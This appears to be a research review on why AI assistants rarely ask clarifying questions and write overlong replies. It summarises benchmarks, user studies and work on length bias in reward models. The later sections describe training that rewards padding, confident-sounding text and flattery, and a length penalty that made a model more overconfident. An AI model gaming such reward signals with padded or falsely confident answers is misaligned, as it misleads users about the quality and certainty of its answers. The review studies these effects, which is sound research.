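In all these tests, someone other than the user decides when the assistant should ask a question. RIFTS relied on forecasts of users' reactions, and most of the others remove something from a request and treat the gap as a reason to ask. Removing information makes a test easy to score, because the researchers know what is missing. But a missing detail is worth asking about only if a guess would probably be wrong or a wrong guess would do real harm, and removing the detail doesn't show whether either is true. Researchers could check VagueBench better by showing people only the vague query and asking what they would do next. It would be better still to ask the people who wrote the original queries whether they would have welcomed a question.

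Most of the tests also give no credit for stating an assumption. An assistant might reply to "Palo Alto Japanese food" by saying it assumes the user wants somewhere for dinner, then list restaurants. VagueBench counts this as an answer, the same as a reply that leaves the assumption unstated, though a stated assumption is much easier for the user to correct. In the research-agent study, when all the details were removed, stated assumptions outnumbered questions in eight of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark. Ask rates alone therefore understate how often models give some sign that information is missing. Even so, most runs in eight of the nine combinations gave no such sign.

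Logic puzzles avoid the dispute over when to ask, because the rules determine which facts a model needs. In the puzzles by Huang and colleagues, asking is part of the task and bothers no one. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models still did worse as the number of missing facts grew, and they often stopped asking too soon. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They could solve these problems when they had all the facts, so the failures came from asking too little. Most of these puzzles come with a list of facts to ask about, and it is probably even harder to know when to stop asking about a user's request, which has no such list.

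## What early answers and clarifying questions do to results and users

A low rate of clarifying questions is a fault only if asking would have led to a better result or a better experience for the user. To find out, researchers have to follow a conversation past the first reply. Some use language models to simulate users, and others recruit real people.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

For *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split about 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In an example from the paper's first version (2025), the problem is how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions his sister, his speed, his target and the melting, one at a time.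 A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours, but the right answer is five.

The instructions covered six tasks: code, database queries, commands for other software, maths problems, table captions, and summaries. In most of them, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. If a model asked about Jay's speed, the user would give it. The conversation ended when the model got the answer right or the user had nothing left to reveal. Models could try several times, and only the best attempt counted.

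Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times. Their scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, with split instructions than with complete ones. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93 to 46 out of 100 on database queries and from 92 to 71 on maths. Splitting the instructions also meant rewording them, but the rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when all the pieces came in one message.

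The models also became much less consistent. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points, while scores in good runs fell by only 16%. Models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went.

The experiment varied when the user supplied information, not whether the model asked for it. A model that asked a perfect question every turn would still have received the facts in pieces, so the 39% drop is not an estimate of how much asking would help. A further test with GPT-4o on four of the tasks better shows what goes wrong.

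| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything repeated at the end | 76.6 |

In the version in the last row, the user ended by telling the model that its answers had been wrong, restating every piece and asking it to try again. The scores imply that GPT-4o then succeeded in about 43% of the conversations that had failed until that point. In a fresh conversation, it would have succeeded in at least 78% of them, because it failed only 9% of the time when all the pieces came in one message. It had the same facts in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering its success rate, most likely its own wrong answers.

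An early answer does less harm when later information doesn't change it. Laban and colleagues also had two models translate German documents into English two sentences at a time, and neither did noticeably worse. Each new piece gave the model more to translate but didn't change what it had already translated, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

Models scored only about 1% higher when warned that the user might reveal the task gradually. The newest of the 15 models date from April 2025, so the drop in scores may be larger or smaller today. All the tasks had reference answers, so the results may not extend to requests like "Write a story".

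### Early answers and long answers

Models nearly always attempted an answer in their first turn in four of the six tasks, but sometimes waited in coding and maths. Laban and colleagues found that scores on these two tasks averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when their first attempt came in the last fifth, so the difference isn't merely due to better models waiting longer.

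The link between early answers and worse results is still a correlation, because the models determined when to answer. Problems that lead to early guesses may also be harder to solve.

The rule for ending conversations may also have created part of the contrast. A conversation ended when the model gave a right answer, so a correct first attempt always came at the end, even if it came on turn two. If Laban and colleagues divided each conversation by the number of turns that actually took place, every correct first attempt fell in the last fifth, and all first attempts in the first fifth were wrong. The contrast could then be large even if waiting did no good. Their description fits this reading but doesn't rule out a division by the number of pieces, which would avoid the problem. A better test would make a model hold back in half of its runs on each problem and compare the results.

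Laban and colleagues suggest that a premature answer contains assumptions that the model later fails to drop. In one maths conversation, a small Llama model first described four irrelevant pastries and eventually gave only half of the calorie count the user wanted. Answers also tended to grow with each attempt. By the end of the split conversations, they were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instructions. Even the correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that they contained code left over from earlier attempts.

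Laban and colleagues ranked each model's ten runs on the same instruction by average reply length. Every length group therefore contains the same problems, which makes this comparison fairer than the one by timing.

| Task | Score with the shortest replies | Score with the longest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 42.5 |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Maths | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Table captions | 25.0 | 21.8 |
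| Summaries | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Commands for other software | 41.5 | 50.8 |

Shorter replies were associated with higher scores in every task except writing commands for other software. Laban and colleagues think this is because longer replies contain more assumptions, whereas a short reply might be a single clarifying question.

But failure can also make replies longer. Answers grow with each attempt and the conversation stops once one succeeds, so conversations that go wrong accumulate longer replies. This doesn't apply to captions and summaries, where the conversation normally continued until the user had supplied everything. In those tasks, though, the scoring put long answers at a disadvantage. The measure for captions penalises words that don't appear in the reference captions, and the researchers cut any summary over 300 words before scoring it. The results are consistent with long replies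 doing harm, but they would look much the same if long replies were mostly a result of conversations going wrong.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

Real people may use an assistant's answers differently than simulated users do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Most had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

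The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but fewer than 34.5% of the answers from people using them did so. Users leaving out symptoms may not explain the whole gap, because the second figure measures the answers people gave after consulting the models, and other steps in that process could also have lowered it.

| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
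|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full text of the scenario | 94.9% |
| The model, at some point in its chat with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Missing symptoms can help explain why the models' rate fell from 95% to an average of about 69%, but not why participants did so much worse than the models they had just consulted. That second drop was larger, at 34 points or more, and it happened after a relevant condition had already appeared on the screen.

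Participants evidently found it hard to tell which suggestions to use. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per chat on average, and about a third of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. This is a problem for the strategy of covering several possibilities in one reply.

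Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, unprompted or in reply to a question from the model.

By a rough estimate, better questioning would have closed only about a fifth of the gap. If it had drawn out every symptom, so that the models named a relevant condition in 95% of chats, and participants had still used those suggestions about half the time, about 48% of their answers would have included a relevant condition. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the models would also have needed to help people choose among their suggestions.

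The control group was better than the people with chatbots at naming relevant conditions and about as good at choosing a course of action. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, so newer models may do better. They also didn't vary how much the models wrote or how often they asked questions, so the study shows where performance was lost but not whether changing either would improve it.

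Bean and colleagues did, however, test whether simulated patients could stand in for real ones. When GPT-4o played the patient, 61% of its answers included a relevant condition, a far higher share than for real people. The simulated patients also struggled with different scenarios than real people did. Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations probably go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated user always supplies all the information eventually and never gives up. Bean and colleagues' results support that, but they also suggest that simulated users are a poor guide to where real users will struggle.

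### What being asked does to the user

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an assistant that either asked two clarifying questions before making a recommendation or made one straight away. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. Every decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference the user hadn't expressed. The questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts.

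Each participant saw three replies of about 200 words, which the researchers had prepared in advance. One reply met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In the smart lock task, for example, the buyer needs the lock installed within a week. If a participant answers that they would rather install it themselves, a faulty reply fits that preference but recommends a lock that takes two weeks to arrive.

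| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies where the user pointed out the fault | 38% | 30% |
| "Understood which requirements and preferences mattered", out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
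| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for pointing out faults. So we can't conclude that questions made people worse at spotting faults, although the difference is in that direction.

People who had answered clarifying questions were more willing to accept both correct and faulty replies. People who weren't asked questions accepted correct replies 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones. With questions, the difference was 24 points, so asking them barely changed how well people told the two apart.

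Whether greater acceptance helps users therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If one reply in ten is faulty, these rates imply that asking first leads people to accept about 13 more correct replies per hundred and one more faulty reply. Most people would probably accept that when choosing a restaurant, though perhaps not when choosing a medicine. In the experiment, two replies in three were faulty, and at that rate asking first leads people to accept five more correct replies per hundred and nine more faulty ones.

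For those figures, the researchers held the number of faults constant by deciding in advance which replies would contain one. The experiment therefore couldn't measure the main benefit of asking, which is that an assistant should make fewer mistakes in ordinary use. It did show a smaller benefit, as requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of replies to 11%.

A clarifying question seems to reduce users' scrutiny most on the subject it concerns. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a reply unchanged when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They pointed out the fault in 23% and 37% of cases, respectively. Zheng and colleagues suggest that after answering a question and seeing their answer reflected in the reply, people treat that part of the task as settled. In terms of grounding, the exchange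 had established what the user preferred but nothing about the delivery date, and users may not have made that distinction.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that people check less carefully when a recommendation suits them. The parts the assistant asked about matched the participant's stated preferences, while the remaining part followed an option chosen at random. Researchers could separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a tailored reply by giving some participants replies based on a form they had filled in a week earlier, with no questions in the chat.

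Participants didn't seem to mind the questions. They rated the effort of answering at 2.8 out of 7 and the usefulness of the questions at about 8 out of 10. But the researchers had chosen these questions carefully, and each came with two ready-made options, so an assistant's own questions might be less welcome. It is also unclear whether asking saved time overall. People spent 26 seconds less reviewing each reply and about 21 seconds less evaluating it, but these figures exclude the time spent answering the questions.

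### Fitting the answer to what the user knows

The right amount of text also depends on the reader. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who learns during a conversation. It divides a topic into concepts, records which concepts depend on others, and tracks how well the user knows each one. A good explanation raises the user's knowledge of a concept by one level, but only as far as their grasp of the underlying concepts allows. A simulated patient who doesn't know what a lymphoma is will get little from an explanation of how one type turns into another.

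The simulated user can also take in only so much per turn. If the load of a turn is *L* and the user's capacity is τ, any load above capacity multiplies the user's progress by

1 / (1 + ((*L* − τ) / τ)²).

At twice the capacity, the user makes half as much progress on each concept.

Lee and colleagues tested nine models with simulated users at three levels of knowledge. For novices, 65% of the concepts the models explained were wasted because the user lacked the groundwork or had too much to absorb. Advanced users already knew 89% of the concepts explained to them. Shorter answers would suit the advanced users, but novices also need the basics first, and cutting text wouldn't supply those.

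No model was best for everyone. Novices learned the most from DeepSeek V4, gaining 15.5 points on the simulator's scale, but it also overloaded them more than almost any other model. Gemini 3.1 Pro overloaded them least, and they gained somewhat less from it, 13.2 points. On this evidence, a novice might be better off with a model that gives too much text.

That result may depend heavily on the formula. If the load grows in proportion to the number of concepts, total learning is greatest when a turn exceeds the user's capacity by about 40%, so a moderate excess always increases learning under this formula. The simulated user also never forgets anything or becomes confused about something it already knew. Real novices do both, and some of them end the conversation.

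To check the simulator, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations between real people and assistants that varied in model or teaching style. When one assistant clearly did better than another with real people, it also did better in simulation about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The simulated and real results agreed in all 13 comparisons for maths novices, but no more often than chance for people with intermediate maths knowledge.

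In the real maths conversations, which didn't involve the simulator, participants took a test before and after talking to the assistant. People who rated the conversation more highly tended to learn slightly less (a correlation of −0.27). The correlation is weak and the reason for it is unclear, though perhaps some people enjoyed being given the solution more than having to work for it. Feeling overloaded had almost no relation to learning overall (−0.05), but advanced users who felt overloaded tended to learn less. A user's impression that a reply was too long, or just right, is therefore poor evidence of how much they learned from it.

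### Less text or more questions

Neither shorter replies nor more questions would serve users better in general. Questions help most when a missing fact would change the whole answer, as in the melting snowballs example, and the user knows that fact. They help less when the assistant can add the missing piece later without redoing its work, or when the user mainly struggles to decide what to do with the answer.

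The evidence for shorter replies is weaker than the evidence for clarifying questions, because none of these experiments tested long and short versions of the same answer on real users. Bean and colleagues' participants might have done better with one well-explained suggestion than with two or three, but they might also have needed more text, such as a sentence on how to tell the conditions apart. Cutting text is safer for advanced users who already know most of what the assistant explains.

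An assistant that asks more will also need to check its answers more carefully, since its users will probably check them less. Zheng and colleagues propose extra checks on the parts of a reply that the assistant asked about. The assistant could also make the user's check easier. For example, after asking who will install the lock, it could put the delivery date next to the deadline so that the user is more likely to notice a two-week wait.

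## How training comes to favour longer answers

Assistants write a lot of extra text even when it does little for users. A common explanation is preference optimisation, the stage of training that relies on comparisons between replies. A slight preference for longer replies in these comparisons can become a strong one in the finished assistant.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers fit a reward model so that its scores predict which of two replies people prefer. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the two replies score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that someone prefers the first is

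1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

Next, developers train the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for what happens if this training runs to its optimum. The probability of each reply becomes proportional to

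(its probability under the starting model) × exp(*r* / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model.

Suppose people slightly favour length for its own sake, so that every 100 extra words add 0.1 to a reply's score. If two replies are otherwise equally good but one is 300 words longer, the longer one scores 0.3 higher and wins about 57% of comparisons. Few people would notice such a weak preference in themselves. But with β at 0.05, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the longer reply against the shorter one by exp(0.3 / 0.05), or about 400. The table shows the effect if the starting model chooses the longer reply only once in 100 times.

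| β | Odds multiplied by | Longer reply after full optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 80% |

When β is 1, training changes the odds by the same factor as in people's choices, about 1.35 (57 to 43). When β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds by that factor twenty times.

Real training usually stops short of the optimum. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score is equivalent to halving β. The example also assumes that the replies are otherwise equally good. If the shorter one earned an extra 0.3 for clarity, the two effects would cancel out. A length bias therefore matters most when the replies' scores would otherwise be close.

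### Early evidence

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the effect of this training was due to length. The researchers trained versions of Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta, on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people had chosen between answers to general questions. In Stack, votes on a technical question-and-answer site determined which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a model had written better and worse replies as instructed.

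| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer reply won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Reply length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the gain in score that length doesn't explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight replies, with no such training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

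The win rates are against the starting model, as judged by OpenAI models instead of humans. Singhal and colleagues compared replies of similar length from before and after training to find how much of the gain in score came from length. With WebGPT, replies of similar length scored almost no higher after training. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies only for being close to a target length, and the win rate was about the same as with ordinary training.

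Length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. With WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight replies from the starting model did worse than replies from the model trained on length, even though it was longer on average. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition, so the assistant learns to lengthen its answers with more description.

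People who compared WebGPT answers preferred the longer one only 56% of the time, close to the 57% in the invented example. Yet the reward model's scores for replies to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model predicted people's choices correctly in 61.5% of pairs, not much better than always picking the longer answer. It had low confidence on most of its training examples, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer reply. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model may rely on it when quality is hard to learn.

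*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of conversations from Anthropic in which people chose the longer reply 58% of the time. One reward model trained on it agreed with people in 81% of pairs where they had chosen the longer reply, but in only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one.

Zhao and colleagues also found that scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. This bias discourages very short replies but does little to favour a 600-word reply over a 300-word one. The invented example counts every 100 words equally, so it may overstate the pressure to lengthen replies that are already long. Scores could level off at a greater length in data with longer replies.

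### What people think of padding

People who choose a longer reply may want its content and not care about its length. To separate the two, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 short questions while changing nothing else (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). GPT-4o then shortened the lengthened answers, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair.

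People preferred the padded version 33.7% of the time, while four reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time on average. The published agreement rate implies that about five in six of the human verdicts were split two to one. The verdict on any one pair is therefore unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain people's overall preference for the shorter versions.

This is consistent with the 56% and 58% in the earlier data, because a longer reply usually contains more, and people modestly prefer it. When the extra length adds no content, they tend to prefer the shorter reply. A reward model that has learned to associate length with quality may then score padded replies too highly.

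That explanation is incomplete, however, because it isn't obvious how these four reward models could have learned to prefer padding from their training data. Length had about the same relation to people's choices there as it did among the raters. People's choices in the data did favour lists and, more weakly, technical language. This may explain part of the preference for padding, since lengthening an answer can also make it more technical. One lengthened answer about exercise, for example, replaced "reduces stress" with a phrase about cortisol levels.

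Developers also use chatbots as judges, to compare finished models and to replace people in producing comparisons for training. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that they differed most from people on length and vagueness. A developer who relies on such judges could therefore reward padding during training and then mistake it for an improvement when testing the model.

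### Newer reward models

Not all reward models favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a padded correct one of about 480. An unbiased reward model would choose the padded correct answer over the wrong one as often as it chose the short correct answer over the wrong one.

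None of the five did. The oldest was no better than chance with ordinary answers, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded, presumably because of its length. Several newer models had the opposite bias, tending to choose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

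The bias in either direction may also have shrunk. When Fein and colleagues had the five models score 64 replies to each of a set of general requests, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 in absolute value. That is far below the 0.72 for WebGPT, although the requests and models were different. Most reward models behind commercial assistants are not public, so we can't assume they still favour long replies.

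A reward model that favours longer answers can make an assistant write more. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, trained two small assistants with an existing reward model. They then trained them again from the same starting point, using a version of the reward model edited to depend less on superficial features such as length, confidence and flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the replies out of 10.

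| Reward model | Qwen3-4B, words | Qwen3-4B, quality | Llama-3.2-3B, words | Llama-3.2-3B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 274 | 4.24 | 301 | 3.85 |
| Original | 331 | 4.29 | 318 | 4.02 |
| Edited | 285 | 4.53 | 291 | 4.01 |

Training with the original reward model added 57 words to Qwen3-4B's average reply, and training with the edited one added 11. Since only the reward model differed, it very probably caused the difference in length. We can't attribute all of that difference to length bias, because the edit could have changed several features at once. Both assistants were already writing nearly 300 words per reply before this training. Their developers' training may have lengthened their replies earlier, but we can't tell from this experiment.

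### The costs of correcting for length

Some preference for longer replies is justified. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and sometimes ask for a long answer. The right correlation between length and score is therefore probably not zero, but nobody knows what it should be.

Correcting for length can also make a reward model less accurate. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing.

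Reward-model accuracy is a poor guide here, however, because it measures agreement with choices that favour length. With Stack, balancing reduced accuracy from 70% to 62%, but training with the balanced reward model shortened the assistant's replies from 203 tokens to 148, and the AI judges preferred them to replies from ordinary training 57% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' correction lowered one reward model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An assistant trained on the corrected model's choices averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its win rate against the starting model was 67% instead of 62%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

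Reducing a reward model's preference for length may not improve its agreement with human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra examples in which a padded reply lost. The rate at which the models chose the padded version fell from about 60% to 45%, but their disagreement with the raters fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

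Correcting for length can also create a different bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in a reply. The strongest penalty reduced the average reply from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 out of 1 and became less reliable as a predictor of whether it was right. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so it probably hadn't lost much knowledge. Training without a penalty had none of these effects.

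Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Reward models already tend to score confident replies higher. In Fein and colleagues' tests, prefacing a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

The penalty may have been unnecessary. Lamparth and colleagues used a reward model that Fein and colleagues give as an example of overcorrection against length. The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues may therefore show the effect of penalising length too much, and a similar penalty might do less harm with a reward model that favours long replies.

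Developers could easily miss such side effects. They often test a correction on a fixed set of replies, but further training changes which replies the assistant writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that has gone too far or shifted the bias to another feature. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. One method reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all replies in a test set. But among replies to the same request, four of the five reward models ended up penalising length.

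Fein and colleagues' own correction did better on this measure. To find a direction that represents padding, they took a reward model's average internal state when reading padded answers and subtracted its average state when reading concise ones. Removing that direction from the model's calculations reduced the average correlation among replies to the same request from 0.10 to 0.04. When choosing the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, the corrected reward models picked a correct one 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

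### Writing more when unsure

Models may also give long replies because they write more when they are unsure of the answer, as people sometimes do. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) call this behaviour in language models verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions with answers of up to three words, told them to be as concise as possible, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. Llama 3 70B was verbose least often, in 14% of replies, compared with 29% for GPT-4o.

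Some verbose replies repeated the question or added details, while others listed several possible answers. For example, one reply to a question about which costumes some teenagers had to wear was "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes.

Verbose replies scored an average of 12 points lower than concise ones on a measure of how much of the correct answer they contained. That measure should favour longer replies, so the real gap may be larger. Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty in four models and found that it increased with the length of the reply. They suggest that when a model is unsure, no informative first word stands out as the most probable, so the model starts with a safe but uninformative word and has to keep writing to complete the sentence.

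This evidence is correlational, and difficult questions might cause both mistakes and longer replies. The study also concerns uncertainty about the answer, whereas an assistant with an unclear request may be unsure what the user wants. That kind of uncertainty doesn't seem to lengthen replies in general, since the vague requests for advice in Baek and colleagues' logs got shorter replies than average requests did.

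The two explanations lead to different predictions. If uncertainty makes replies longer, then giving a model the fact it lacks should shorten its reply, even in models that haven't been through preference optimisation. If biased rewards are responsible, replies should get longer during preference optimisation, even for questions the model can answer with confidence.

Researchers could test both predictions by training the same model twice, once with a biased reward model and once with a corrected one, then giving each version the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Liu and colleagues ran something close to the training comparison and showed that the reward model affects answer length. The evidence that uncertainty also contributes is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the information available to a model while keeping the question fixed.

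Both explanations could be true, and one could reinforce the other. If training penalises short admissions of doubt, a model that is unsure may learn to list several answers and state each firmly.

### From length to over-response

A model rewarded for length could write a longer story without adding a plan for writing one. So length bias alone doesn't explain why the extra text so often answers questions the user hasn't asked.

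Pressure to write more probably leads to over-response when a request needs only a short answer, and to wordiness when the request is open-ended. An assistant asked whether 17 is prime, for example, can lengthen its reply only by explaining, repeating itself or adding something new.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran another test that comes closer to over-response. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to research questions to touch on many related matters in little detail, then rewrite those versions to cover the most relevant matter in more depth at roughly the same length. The reward models scored the broad answer higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from those of the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs. The raters were three of the researchers, which weakens the comparison with human judgement. The result still suggests that some reward models give broader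 answers higher scores even when they are no longer. But the broad answers were also vague, whereas an unrequested plan for a story can be specific.

To test for over-response directly, researchers could compare two replies of equal length, one that uses all its words to answer the request and one that answers it more briefly and then adds something the user didn't ask for. If reward models favoured the second kind more than users did, correcting for length wouldn't solve the problem, because an assistant could meet a tighter limit by shortening the answer and keeping the additions. Lamparth and colleagues' penalty shortened replies by about a sixth, but accuracy also fell, which suggests that the penalty removed more than the least useful words.

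## How training and written instructions discourage questions

Correcting for length bias can shorten an assistant's replies, but it gives the assistant no reason to ask a clarifying question such as "Which deposit?" before answering. Preference optimisation also puts such questions at a disadvantage, because most of their value comes later in the conversation, after they have been scored.

### Scoring one reply at a time

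*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) explains why training discourages clarifying questions. Raters usually compare single replies to a request, so training favours the reply that looks best by itself, while the user cares about the whole conversation. A clarifying question helps the user only after they have answered it and the assistant has replied again, and raters who compare first replies don't see those later turns.

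Suppose a user asks for a comedy to watch tonight but doesn't mention that it must also suit a ten-year-old, last less than two hours and be on a service the user pays for. Assume that a comedy chosen without that information has a one-in-three chance of meeting each unstated requirement. If the assistant recommends a film at once, the film will meet two of the four requirements on average. If the user objects and names one more requirement, the next film will meet about 2.7 on average. If the assistant instead starts by asking about all three unstated requirements, its first reply recommends nothing, but its second recommends a film that meets all four.

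| Requirements met | Recommend at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| First reply, counting only what the request states | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| First reply, counting everything the user needs | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Second reply, counting everything the user needs | 2.7 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A rater who sees only the first replies will probably choose the recommendation. The rater didn't write the request and doesn't know about the ten-year-old, so the film looks like a perfect answer. Herlihy and colleagues treat raters' inability to reliably infer what users want as a separate problem from scoring a single turn. Here the two problems make each other worse, because the rater sees neither the better recommendation a question could have led to nor what is wrong with the guess.

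Adding up the scores from both turns wouldn't fix this, because the assistant that recommends at once would total 4.7 and the one that asks would total 4. Asking scores higher only if the assistant is judged on the conversation's final result, which is the right test for somebody who will watch one film. The total may be fairer for somebody collecting ideas, who gets some use out of every reply.

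The argument also depends on raters not thinking ahead. A rater can prefer "Who's watching?" to a blind guess, and developers can tell raters to do so. One principle in Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) is to choose the response that asks the user for clarification if unsure. Herlihy and colleagues present their account of raters as a conjecture and did not test it on raters. The obvious test is to show raters what followed each reply. Training that takes later turns into account is based on the same idea.

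One experiment tested whether asking a question first leads to better recommendations. GPT-4 recommended films to a simulated user with up to four requirements, and the score was the share of requirements that the films met. Asking a question scored nothing at the first step, but the recommendation at the second step scored much higher than an immediate one, especially when the request had stated at most one requirement. The setup favoured asking, though, because the simulated user always answered truthfully and the conversation ended with the first recommendation, so the user couldn't object to a poor one.

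GPT-4's direct answers to the vaguest film requests were longer than its replies that covered several cases, and its questions were the shortest of all. It filled the direct answers with explanations and long lists of films. A rater who somewhat preferred longer replies would therefore have had a second reason to mark the questions down. Long answers to vague requests may be peculiar to GPT-4 or to film recommendations, since the advice logs that Baek and colleagues studied show shorter replies to vague requests.

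Even a rater with perfect judgment could reward clarifying questions only on requests that needed them. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that comparison data contain too many clear requests, which many good replies can satisfy without a question. Their model-based classifier rated more than 23% of a sample of 600 chatbot requests as severely underspecified. If the requests used in training are clearer than those in the sample, the assistant gets little practice with requests where a question would help.

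### Models in other people's conversations

*Grounding Gaps*, which Shaikh and colleagues first posted in 2023, directly examined the effect of training. Its models are now several generations old, but it followed one model through training step by step, which nobody can do with logs of finished assistants.

To compare models with people, the researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which volunteers or paid workers gave emotional support, taught English, or asked for donations to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages for three grounding acts.

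| Share of messages | Follow-up questions: people, GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgments: people, GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions: people, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9%, 10.8% | 12.9%, 1.1% | 3.1%, 0% |
| Teaching | 12.0%, 11.6% | 16.6%, 5.7% | 3.8%, 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2%, 1.7% | 6.1%, 1.8% | 0.3%, 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. Weighting the nine comparisons in their table equally gives about 73%, so the figure depends on the averaging method. The difference also varied considerably between comparisons. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, and the persuaders hardly ever asked a clarifying question.

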